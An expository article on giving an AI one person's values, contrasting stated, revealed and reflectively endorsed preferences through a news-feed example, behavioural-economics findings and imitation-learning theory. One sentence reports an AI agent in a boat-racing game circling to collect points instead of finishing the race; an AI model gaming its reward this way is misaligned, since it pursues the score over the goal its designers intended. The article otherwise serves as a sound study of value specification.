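# Giving an AI one person's values by copying behaviour or self-report

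## What it means to give an AI a person's values

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Much of the work concerns society or humanity at large, but some proposals start from one individual, called the principal, on whose behalf an AI acts. The AI would study what that person does, ask what they want, or run a working model of their mind, and then act accordingly. These proposals all assume that the person has values to copy, and for most people, more than one thing could count as their values.

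Suppose a woman says she wants to read 30 minutes of informative news a day on her phone, but she spends 110 minutes, mostly on whatever angers her. If she saw these figures, learned how much sleep she loses to the habit and thought it over carefully, she would choose 45 minutes, with some entertainment among the news. An AI will soon decide what her feed shows and when it stops. Should it learn the 30 minutes she says she wants, the 110 she spends or the 45 she would choose on reflection?

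The woman is invented, but people who rate AI answers show a milder version of her problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who said they cared about a quality favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on textual measures of it. Their stated priorities therefore gave some information about their ratings, but little about the concrete features they rewarded.

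Alignment researchers often leave the word "values" undefined. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. The figure for preferences is more reliable, because readers agreed on that question about 86% of the time, compared with 75% on whether a paper defined value at all. After correcting for chance, agreement on whether a paper defined value was only 0.22 out of 1. The sample also leans towards preferences because it includes only papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on training models with human feedback.

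### Dispositions, values and preferences

A disposition is a tendency to act, judge or feel in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the person is aware of it. The circumstances need never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a glass, which is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Something can also mask a disposition. A glass in thick packing material would survive a blow, but many philosophers (not all) would still call it fragile. Likewise, the woman may be disposed to put the phone down after half an hour, but a log of her evenings would not show this because the next video starts before she can act on it.

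In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes values in terms of dispositions. Valuing one's marriage consists partly in being disposed to say that one does, but also in being disposed to spend time working through tensions without resenting it, to give no serious thought to affairs, and to feel alarm when one's spouse seems to change. Saying that one values something is one part of a broad pattern of action, feeling and thought that makes up the value.

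A person's urges, statements and actions can conflict. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, describes a dieter in front of a chocolate cake who feels the urge to eat it, sincerely says that he wants to refrain, and turns his eyes away. Schwitzgebel sees this as a mix of dispositions that doesn't clearly amount to wanting the cake or wanting to refrain. If he is right, there may be no hidden fact about what the news reader "really" wants that a better instrument could find. Her wanting would consist of the whole mix, and somebody would have to decide which part of it an AI should serve.

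One way to decide is to use the definition that the philosopher David Lewis proposes in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), which counts a thing as a value exactly when people in ideal conditions would tend to value it. On this definition, the angry hour doesn't count if the woman would not care for it when rested and well informed. But two people who disagree about which conditions are ideal could attribute different values to her.

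A preference is a thinner thing than a value: it ranks options. Three kinds matter here, and the news reader has one of each.

- A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, an interview or an instruction (30 minutes).
- A revealed preference is the ranking of options that would explain a person's actual choices (110 minutes).
- A reflectively endorsed preference is what a person would stand by after informed and careful thought (45 minutes).

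Both statements and choices can mislead an observer about what a person values. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models, observes that statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while choices are the product of context and trade-offs. A ranking of preferences inferred from choices can be badly wrong. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, although they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their preferences from the results would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

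A person's choices can even reveal two rankings that conflict. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, work through a person who gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later. An effort costs this person 4 units of well-being and brings back 6 units one period afterwards. Seen from a week away, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future:

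−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1

The result is positive, so the person plans to make the effort. When the day comes, the cost is immediate and only the benefit is halved:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

People sometimes back out of what they had decided to do. Suppose a woman sets a limit on Sunday to close an app at half past ten so that she will be rested in the morning, then overrides it on Monday. Both are choices, and an AI trained on her Sunday choices would learn the opposite of one trained on her Monday choices.

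A different weakness of reflective endorsement is that nobody can observe it until the person has reflected. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) holds that people rarely have ready-made preferences to extract, and that in new contexts they form preferences as they reflect. The woman's answer of 45 minutes may therefore not exist until she thinks it through, and a different conversation might have led her to 35 or 60.

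Engineers who want to put any of this into a machine work with two further objects. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, often written π(a | s), where a is the action and s the situation. The woman's policy might give a probability of 0.8 to opening an angry headline when she is alone at ten at night. A reward function is a numerical score for outcomes or actions, which stands for a goal: one point for each minute of informative reading, say, or minus two for each minute of lost sleep. Her policy describes what she does, while a reward function is a hypothesis about what she does it for. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. (Researchers in that area also speak of a "value function", meaning the reward a system can expect from a given state onwards. It has little to do with values in the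 ordinary sense.)

### What the AI could aim at

The philosopher Iason Gabriel divides alignment into a technical question, how to encode values in an AI so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative question, which values to encode. On the normative question, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible targets, mostly for the case of one person and one AI. The news feed would differ under each target.

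| Target | The AI does | With the woman's news feed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | stops at exactly 30 minutes, in the middle of a flood warning if need be |
| Expressed intentions | what she means it to do | keeps her informed in about half an hour, and lets the flood warning run over |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour suggests she prefers | supplies 110 minutes of whatever angers her |
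| Informed or ideal preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | supplies 45 minutes with some entertainment |
| Interests | what is best for her, objectively speaking | supplies whatever leaves her healthy, rested and informed, even an amount she would never pick |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | also leaves out a false story about a stranger that she would have enjoyed |

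Few researchers defend literal obedience. Gabriel gives the examples of King Midas and an AI agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. An AI that understood the traveller's intention would avoid this. But people also form intentions based on bad information, and a fast-moving AI will meet situations about which its principal never formed an intention.

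Revealed preferences are practical to use because the data already exist. But Gabriel points out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The woman's 110 minutes could reflect a taste for anger, a fear of missing some threat, or a reluctance to go to bed, and these call for quite different feeds. Gabriel also doubts that choices carry authority, because people choose things that harm them, sometimes want to harm others, and come to want less when they have had little.

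Using informed preferences instead removes many errors, but somebody has to design a filter to produce them. Bad goals can also remain. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal. If the woman, after careful thought, still wanted her feed to help her hound a colleague, an AI with this target would help. Her objective interests seem a safer target, and Gabriel thinks disagreement about the core of well-being (health, security, education, relationships and so on) is fairly narrow. But something can be in her interest without her having any right to it, and Gabriel gives stealing as an example.

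Gabriel favours principles because they can combine a person's direction with limits on what the AI may do. Someone has to choose the principles, so he looks for a fair way for people who disagree to choose them. This is hard to reconcile with proposals to copy one individual, which are attractive because the AI can take its values from that person.

### Four routes from a person to an AI

Proposals differ in what they take from the person, and four routes cover most of them.

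The AI can imitate the person's behaviour. Imitation learning trains a system to act as a demonstrator does. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded situation and the action the person took in it as an example to copy.

An AI can infer a person's goals from her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain what she did. The AI then pursues that reward by its own means, perhaps more effectively than she could.

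It can take her word. She writes an instruction or answers questions, and the AI acts on what she said.

An AI can also emulate the person, which means running a model of her mind detailed enough to think and act as she would in new situations. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay, recommends using imitation learning for this. According to the essay, the biggest obstacle is setting up the training so that the model has to predict only the human, not the outside world.

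The choice of method partly determines the target. Imitation and inference start from the 110 minutes, and taking her word starts from the 30. An emulation could in principle reach the 45 if somebody gave it the figures and time to think. But a faithful emulation left to run the feed on an ordinary evening would open the angry headlines, as she does. Gabriel argues that learning from examples only moves the normative question, because somebody still has to decide whose conduct, and which data, the AI should learn from.

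### Three tests of success

An AI could succeed with the woman in three separate ways: by predicting her in familiar situations, by predicting her in new ones, and by acting for her good. Both kinds of prediction help show whether the AI acquired her values, but even accurate predictions don't show whether those were the right values to give it.

Ellis and Huang's experiment measures how well AI agents predict people's choices in familiar situations. The 267 participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent. One agent received a participant's choices and another received the instructions. Each agent's score was the share of the participant's 13 later choices, between similar lotteries, that it predicted correctly. Some pairs set a clearly better lottery against a clearly worse one, and if a participant chose the worse one, an agent scored by choosing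 it too. That is the right way to score prediction, but it doesn't measure whether the agent served the participant.

New situations are harder, because people's choices give reliable information only about situations they actually meet. Gabriel mentions emergencies, where records are thin and the stakes may be high. Engineers call it distribution shift when the situations a system meets in use differ from those it was trained on. In Sotala's historical example, American law gave landowners all the space above their land until aircraft made the rule absurd, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's decision to treat the airways as public. A record of what landowners had preferred, without their reasons, would not have shown how to revise the rule. For the woman, a comparable new situation might be the week her own sister becomes the subject of the angry headlines.

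Beshears and colleagues use the term "normative preferences" for preferences that represent a person's actual interests, as distinct from those revealed by their choices. One example is a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate such stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may reflect confusion about risk more than a willingness to bear it. An AI that copied her would reproduce her behaviour accurately, but this would be bad for her pension. How to define her actual interests is open to some dispute, because what she would endorse on reflection may differ from what is objectively best for her.

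The news feed shows that an AI can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still serve her badly. Suppose an AI trains on three months of the woman's logs. It learns that late in the evening she opens the angriest headline on the screen, and that she gives up after about 110 minutes, so it arranges the feed to match. The following month she reads for 110 minutes a day, as the AI predicted, so in familiar situations its predictions have almost no error. By the standard she would endorse on reflection, it has given her 65 minutes too many every day, or about 395 hours over a year, and little of the entertainment she would have liked. More data would not help, since the AI already predicts her behaviour correctly. She would have reason to prefer an AI that closed the feed after 45 minutes, even though it would be worse at predicting what she does when left alone with her phone.

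## Why people's statements and choices diverge

Economists have usually trusted choices over statements, because people have to spend money to buy something but can say anything for free. In 1938, Paul Samuelson developed a theory for this practice. Economists at the time explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that goods gave the buyer, but nobody could measure utility reliably. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals a preference for the first. The weak axiom of revealed preference also requires her choices to be consistent, so if she has picked basket A when she could afford B, she must never pick B when she can afford A.

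Suppose basket A holds four coffees and two teas, and basket B holds two coffees and five teas. She buys A in January, and one of two things might happen in February.

| | Coffee | Tea | Her money | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | €2 | €1 | €10 | €10 | €9 | A |
| February, first version | €3 | €1 | €11 | €14 | €11 | B |
| February, second version | €1 | €2 | €12 | €8 | €12 | B |

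In January she could afford either basket and took A. In the first February she could no longer afford A, so buying B is consistent with January. In the second she could have had A for €8 and paid €12 for B, and no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases. In general, if she buys x at prices p and a different basket y at prices p′, the axiom requires:

if p·y ≤ p·x, then p′·x > p′·y

Here p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p.

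The theory is appealing because it needs no access to anybody's mind. In a paper on the economist Amartya Sen, Nuno Martins quotes Ian Little, who in 1949 called the new approach more scientifically respectable because it must be possible to explain a consistent person's behaviour "without reference to anything other than behavior". As Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) write in *Does choice change preferences?*, preferences then become nothing more than schemes for organising people's choices.

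Such a scheme can be consistent and still misrepresent the person. A news reader who opens the angriest headline every night satisfies the axiom, whatever she thinks of the habit. The coffee drinker might break it only because she had tea-loving guests in February.

Some statements and choices also seem to conflict only because they concern different questions. Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences* (2008) gives the example of people who say they would prefer to own a Ferrari but drive a Toyota Matrix. They rank the Ferrari first if price doesn't matter and the Toyota first if it does, so their statement and their choice are consistent.

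### Sen's objection

If an economist infers a person's interests from whatever she chooses, then that person pursues her own interests by definition, even when she gives away her coat. Sen (1977) criticised this "definitional egoism" in *Rational Fools*. He wrote that a choice may reflect "a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one (quoted in the online essay *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

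Sen distinguishes two ways in which other people can affect a person's choice. She acts from sympathy when their suffering makes her feel worse, so that helping them also helps her. She acts from commitment when she does what she thinks is right, even if she expects to be worse off. He illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose and is annoyed when he takes the large apple, even though the first boy says he would have chosen the small one, which is the one he got.

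The reply would be a good one if the first boy preferred the small apple or took pleasure in the other's enjoyment. But his annoyance suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one out of politeness. Mark Peacock, in the *Introduction* to a book on Sen's idea of commitment, finds that the example leaves much unclear, and this reading does depend on how one interprets the annoyance. Still, the example shows why anyone who wants to predict the boy's choices or act for him needs to know his motive. If he found two apples when he was alone, he would take the small one if he preferred small apples, but could take the large one if he had only been polite. A record of him taking small apples in company would not show which motive he had.

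Beliefs cause a similar problem. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he preferred death to a life with her. An observer has to know what someone believes before inferring a preference from their choice. The observer would normally find out by asking, but Samuelson's approach was meant to avoid relying on such testimony.

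### What distorts statements

Hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they do pay, is the distortion economists have measured most often. To measure it, researchers need a way of selling things that gives buyers a reason to be honest about what they would pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes one called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. A buyer names the most she would pay for a mug, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy the mug at that price. Otherwise, she goes without. If the mug is worth €5 to her, naming €3 could make her miss the chance to buy it for €4, and naming €8 could force her to pay €7. Researchers then compare the figures buyers name with the answers people give when they only imagine the offer.

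John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 experimental studies in 2001 and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three on average. Some experiments had used different methods to measure hypothetical and real values, so a difference between methods could be mistaken for a difference between what people said and what they did with real money. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) therefore included only studies that used the same method for both, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of hypothetical to real value was 2.60, but the median was 1.35, meaning that people overstated by 35% or less in half of the comparisons. A few very large ratios, one of them above 25, raised the mean.

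The size of the bias depends on what is for sale. In one early experiment that Murphy and colleagues cite, what people said they would pay for pints of strawberries matched what they paid, whereas a series of experiments on hunting permits found consistent overstatement. The bias also grows with the amount stated. Murphy and colleagues' simplest model predicts that someone who states a value of $7.18 would actually pay $3.89, and someone who states $26.55 would pay $10.24. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies, all of consumer products and services, and found an average overstatement of 21%, with larger overstatements for expensive goods and for specialty goods, which buyers research at length. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found overstatement by a factor of two. An AI therefore could not use a single rate to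 discount what people say they would pay.

Two analyses reach different conclusions about which form of question works best, partly because they classify questions differently. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options than when they named a figure. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when researchers inferred a price from choices among products than when they asked for it directly. Murphy and colleagues count a yes-or-no question about a fixed price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. Murphy and colleagues also warn that their results change with the statistical model, and that there is no theory of the bias for deciding which model is right.

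*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies and found that several techniques reduce the bias. One is "cheap talk", a script that warns respondents about the bias before they answer. Another is a follow-up question about how certain they are. A third, "consequentiality", stresses that honest answers matter, and Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* reports that it narrowed the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. If that figure holds up, much of the bias comes from people answering carelessly when their answers have no consequences. A person who instructs an AI to spend her own money should therefore overstate less than she would in a questionnaire, though this is an inference from surveys about goods and is unlikely to hold for every kind of instruction.

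People also shade their answers towards what others approve of, which psychologists call social desirability bias. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports a 2012 finding by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in an imagined version of it. Turning down imaginary money is an easy way to look decent, but the participants may also have meant what they said and failed to foresee the temptation. An answer given only to look good reveals little about a person's values, whereas a sincere answer can reveal an ideal that she falls short of and that her conduct would never show. When the news reader says "informative" news, she could be trying to look good, stating a sincere ideal, or doing some of both.

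People can be sincere and still be wrong about themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson examined how well people can report the causes of their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked for their reasons, no shoppers mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

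Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further and swapped what people had chosen. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still had not noticed 70% by the end of the experiment. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers also compared how certain, specific and emotional the explanations were. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference between explanations for swapped and unswapped faces, so these qualities would not have helped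 a listener tell an invented reason from a real one.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* lists similar results for taste and smell. It also lists experiments on matters people may care about more than a choice between two strangers' faces, in which false feedback shifted their political attitudes or reversed moral attitudes they had stated moments before. The article presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect some swaps. The failure may therefore be partly one of reporting, and more of the original preference may survive than the 87% suggests. A wrong account of why someone chose a face doesn't mean they had no preference. The wrong account matters most when an AI uses the stated reason to work out what the person would want in a new case.

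In other cases, people's answers depend partly on how they are asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this with pairs of bets in the early 1970s. For example, one bet might offer a 90% chance of €10 and another a 10% chance of €90, so that each is worth €9 on average. Asked to choose, many people take the safer bet. Asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier bet. The usual explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when naming a price and on the odds when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversal among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino, so higher stakes don't eliminate it, though they seem to eliminate hypothetical bias. An AI would buy these gamblers the riskier bet if it learned their preferences from prices, but the safer one if it learned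 from their choices.

Similarly, people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Rotteveel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found selling prices were on average 3.28 times buying prices. The gap is large in both hypothetical studies and real transactions. One reason for such instability may be that survey questions are too demanding. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a health economics paper, questions whether people have stable rankings to report, because constructing a complete and consistent ranking that holds in every context would take enormous mental effort.

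Preferences don't always shift like this. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, people chose between combinations of small milkshakes. The researchers kept the test conditions fixed, did not rely on verbal reports and limited each participant to 200 ml so that nobody got full. Choices stayed stable and were consistent with participants' bids for the drinks. The researchers caution that the drinks were closely related and easy to substitute for each other. Deciding on a career or a marriage is very different from choosing between such similar options.

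### What distorts choices

Beshears and colleagues name five factors that make a person's revealed preferences more likely to differ from her actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that spread costs and benefits over time.

A passive choice is the outcome a person gets by doing nothing. Employers in the United States can enrol workers in a retirement plan automatically, and a worker who stays in may never have considered the matter. Similarly, a person who does nothing is not an organ donor under an opt-in rule but is one under an opt-out rule. *Nudging to donate organs* examines what such a person might prefer if she takes the default to be a recommendation from experts. She may have no preference between donating and not donating and simply follow advice, or she may have a real preference for doing whatever the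 experts recommend. Her registration record is the same in both cases, but an AI that moved her to a country with the other rule would need to know which case applied.

Complexity and inexperience can lead people to choose badly even when they think carefully, for example when they face dozens of investment funds or great uncertainty about the future. Practice helps when the results come quickly, as they do when choosing lunch, but a worker saves for retirement only once and doesn't learn until she retires whether she did it well. Marketing can also lead people into mistakes, from which another party stands to gain. The same applies to online platforms that optimise for engagement, because they select what a person sees by its effect on what she does next.

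*Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues that people's choices sometimes promote their welfare and sometimes don't. It points out that people can mispredict how an option will affect them, and that their tastes can change in ways they don't foresee. For example, an enthusiastic meat-eater may come to love salad and despise meat. Her order at a steakhouse was not a mistake at the time, but it would be a poor guide to stocking her kitchen ten years later.

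A choice can also be the best of several bad options. A man who takes a night shift shows that he prefers it to unemployment, and perhaps to a longer commute, but not that he likes working at night. An AI that used his record to find him more night shifts would have mistaken the best option available to him for what he ideally wants. Asking him what he would do if he could choose freely would produce a hypothetical answer, with the usual weaknesses, but it would provide information that no purchase or job application could.

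People can pursue things that give them little pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues separated wanting from liking in experiments on rodents. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips when they taste sugar. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will not go and get food, but they still lick their lips when somebody puts sugar in their mouths. Animals with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food without showing more signs of enjoying it. Berridge has used the distinction to explain addiction, in which craving can grow while pleasure does not. It is less certain how much of ordinary life the distinction explains, but it does mean that even a complete record of a person's choices measures wanting, and that learning what they like requires other evidence.

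### A plan that fails on the day

Present bias is the most exactly worked-out of these distortions. It explains the person who gives later costs and benefits half their weight, and so plans an effort and then backs out. Economists generalise that example as

utility = u(now) + β × later utility

where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of everything that is not immediate (one half in that example). Let β be 0.6, and take a task that costs 8 units of effort today and pays 10 tomorrow. Its value a day ahead is

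0.6 × (−8 + 10) = +1.2

and its value on the day is

−8 + 0.6 × 10 = −2

The model also gives the range in which a plan fails like this. Suppose a task has a cost c on the day it is done and a benefit b the day after. A person planning ahead intends to do it if b is greater than c, but when the day comes she does it only if b is greater than c/β. With c = 8 and β = 0.6, the second threshold is about 13.3, so she will break her plan if the benefit is between 8 and 13.3. Above that range she does the task as planned, and below it she never plans to do it. If the benefit is 10, an observer who assumes she has no present bias will see her refuse and wrongly conclude that the benefit is worth less than 8 to her.

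People who know this about themselves try to commit themselves in advance. An immediate fine of more than 2 units for skipping the task would make her do it. If she is sure the fine will work, she gains by agreeing to it the day before, because she gets her 1.2 units and never pays the fine. Dieters who keep no ice cream in the house, an example in *Be Happy*, do something similar.

When a person refuses a task she had planned to do, the refusal may be a mistake or a sound response to new information. One reason to trust the plan is that she agrees with it on every other day. A week ahead, the task seems worth doing, and the day after it she has the 10 units and the effort is behind her. But she also learns things on the day. If she slept badly and the task would now take 12 units of effort, refusing is right by the planner's own standard. An observer can't tell from a single refusal whether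 it came from present bias or a bad night.

### Five mice or one

The experiments on prices compare what people say and do when buying, and Bostyn and colleagues made the same comparison for a moral choice. Students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw an electric shock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of the 192 students who faced this situation, 16% did not press the button. A separate group of 83 students read a description of it, and 34% of them said they would not press the button.

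All of the students had first judged ten imaginary "trolley" dilemmas, in which sacrificing one person saves several. Those who approved more of such sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined mouse dilemma (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no link). In the real mouse dilemma, the odds ratio was 1.35, too small to distinguish from chance. The students' judgments were therefore of little use in predicting what they would do, but they were related to how the decision felt. Students who approved more of sacrifice had less doubt and discomfort about their decision, and if they pressed the button, they did so faster.

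In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), Bostyn suggests that fewer people refused in the laboratory because people who only imagine a dilemma can pick the most socially acceptable option without having to live with the result. The original article also considers that people who have never faced such a dilemma imagine it badly. Neither explanation shows which answer better expresses a student's values. Real mice may have made the harm vivid and brought out what people cared about, or 20 seconds in front of a timer may be a bad setting for moral thought.

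The result calls for caution because, on average, the students were 55% sure that no shock would come. However, only 12 were completely certain, most felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the sceptics did not change the findings. The two groups were also different people, so nobody knows how many individuals would have contradicted themselves. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford also point out that they had already compared real and hypothetical versions with people as the victims. Those earlier versions took away benefits such as donated meals and inflicted no pain.

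The claim about prediction is less well supported than the claim about the two percentages. Two other psychologists, Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt, tested whether opinions predicted the imagined choice better than the real one and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept this but reply that the study was far too small for that test. They calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a link between opinions and choice in the real dilemma if the odds ratio was 1.74, so it could have missed a link as weak as 1.35. The study does make a strong link unlikely, and an AI would need a strong link to rely on a person's answers to imaginary dilemmas when acting for her in an emergency.

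### When to trust which

A person's choices are most reliable as evidence of her values when she makes them actively and often, knows the options, feels the result soon and has nobody trying to steer her. What she usually eats for breakfast is better evidence than her answer to a survey about breakfast. But what she says may reflect what she cares about better than a pension plan she joined by default or a purchase she made at midnight from an advertisement. Her statements are also the only evidence about options she has never had. They become less reliable as the question gets more remote from her life, involves more money or has one answer that sounds more admirable than the other. Her choices and her statements may both be poor evidence when a decision is rare, complicated and unfamiliar, such as whether to accept a risky operation, because she has no practice in choosing and no settled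 view to report.

These judgments about likely error depend on a standard, and economists have used opposite ones. Murphy and colleagues assume that what people pay is an unbiased measure of what a thing is worth to them, so when people say they would pay more than they do, the statement counts as the error. Research on present bias usually treats the earlier plan as the standard and the later act as the error. Either standard can be sensible in a given case, but the figures alone can't show which to use. If a shopper pays €40 on impulse for a lamp that she had calmly valued at €25, her statement was €15 too low by the first standard, while by the second she overpaid by €15.

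Older welfare economics avoided this problem by assuming, according to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, that each person's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant features of the situation, and revealed in choice. If all of these assumptions hold, it does not matter which of a person's choices one consults. Behavioural research has shown that actual choices systematically violate the assumptions about consistency and context. Economists can try to remove the biases, but *Be Happy* reports the objection that if biases are as common as behavioural economists believe, it is hard to identify what would remain without them.

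Beshears and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence, none of which they equate with a person's interests. An economist can require people to decide without a default, look at what they settle on after long experience, or average many choices in the hope that errors cancel. She can also ask people what they want, see what they choose once they have better information, or build a statistical model that estimates their preferences and mistakes together. Each method has limits. Averaging, for instance, cancels only errors that point in different directions, so it doesn't remove present bias, which pushes everyone to postpone.

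For the news reader, this evidence counts more heavily against the 110 minutes in her logs than against the 30 she stated. She reads late at night, when the pleasure is immediate and the bad effects come in the morning. The next video starts automatically, and a company has chosen the headlines to keep her there. Her stated 30 minutes is probably somewhat too low, because it sounds respectable and she gave up nothing by saying it. An AI could choose the midpoint, 70 minutes, but that would be right only if the two errors were the same size, and nothing in her statements or logs suggests that they are.

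## Training an AI to imitate a person's behaviour

Imitation seems to avoid the question of whether the news reader wants 30, 45 or 110 minutes, because the AI only has to do what she does. Nobody has to write down a goal for it. As de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine recount in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), behavioural cloning dates back to 1964. It has three steps:

1. Record the person as a list of pairs, each holding a situation s and the action a that she took in it.
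2. Among all the policies the system can represent, find the one that makes her recorded actions most probable.
3. Run that policy in her place.

The second step means choosing the policy π that maximises

log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ)

Suppose the log shows 100 evenings with an angry headline at the top of the screen, and the woman opened it on 80 of them. If a policy opens it with probability p, the log-probabilities it assigns to her choices sum to 80 log p + 20 log(1 − p). Training maximises this sum, which is largest at p = 0.8, so the clone will open the headline 80% of the time, as she did. Real situations never repeat exactly, so engineers use a neural network that generalises from similar ones. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that language models learn to continue text by the same method, with the text so far as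 the situation and the next piece of text as the action.

### How errors compound

Suppose a clone has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what the person would do. Its chance of completing 100 steps without departing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one departure.

An AI that copies a person's behaviour with a 1% error rate would get one answer wrong on average in a test of 100 unrelated questions, which would hardly matter. But an action changes the situations that follow. If an AI driver drifts towards the kerb, it reaches a position that the person never drove in, so the recordings of the person's driving don't show how to recover. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings.

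The table compares two extreme cases for a clone that makes a mistake at one step in a thousand while it is in familiar situations. In one, a mistake has no effect on later steps. In the other, every step after the first mistake is also wrong.

| Steps in the run | Wrong steps on average, if mistakes have no effect on later steps | Wrong steps on average, if the clone never recovers |
|---|---|---|
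| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

In the last column, doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that things can't get much worse than this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

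cost of the clone ≤ cost of the person + εT²

Here T is the number of steps, ε is the clone's error rate in the situations the person herself meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) caps the bound at T, since a run can't go wrong at more steps than it has. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, εT² is 100, which is the highest possible total cost, so the bound guarantees nothing.

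### Asking about the situations the clone reaches

A person's recordings don't show a clone how she would get out of trouble she never got into. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples. It first trains a clone on the person's recordings. The clone then acts, the person says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and her answers go into the dataset. A new clone trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a human, and in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

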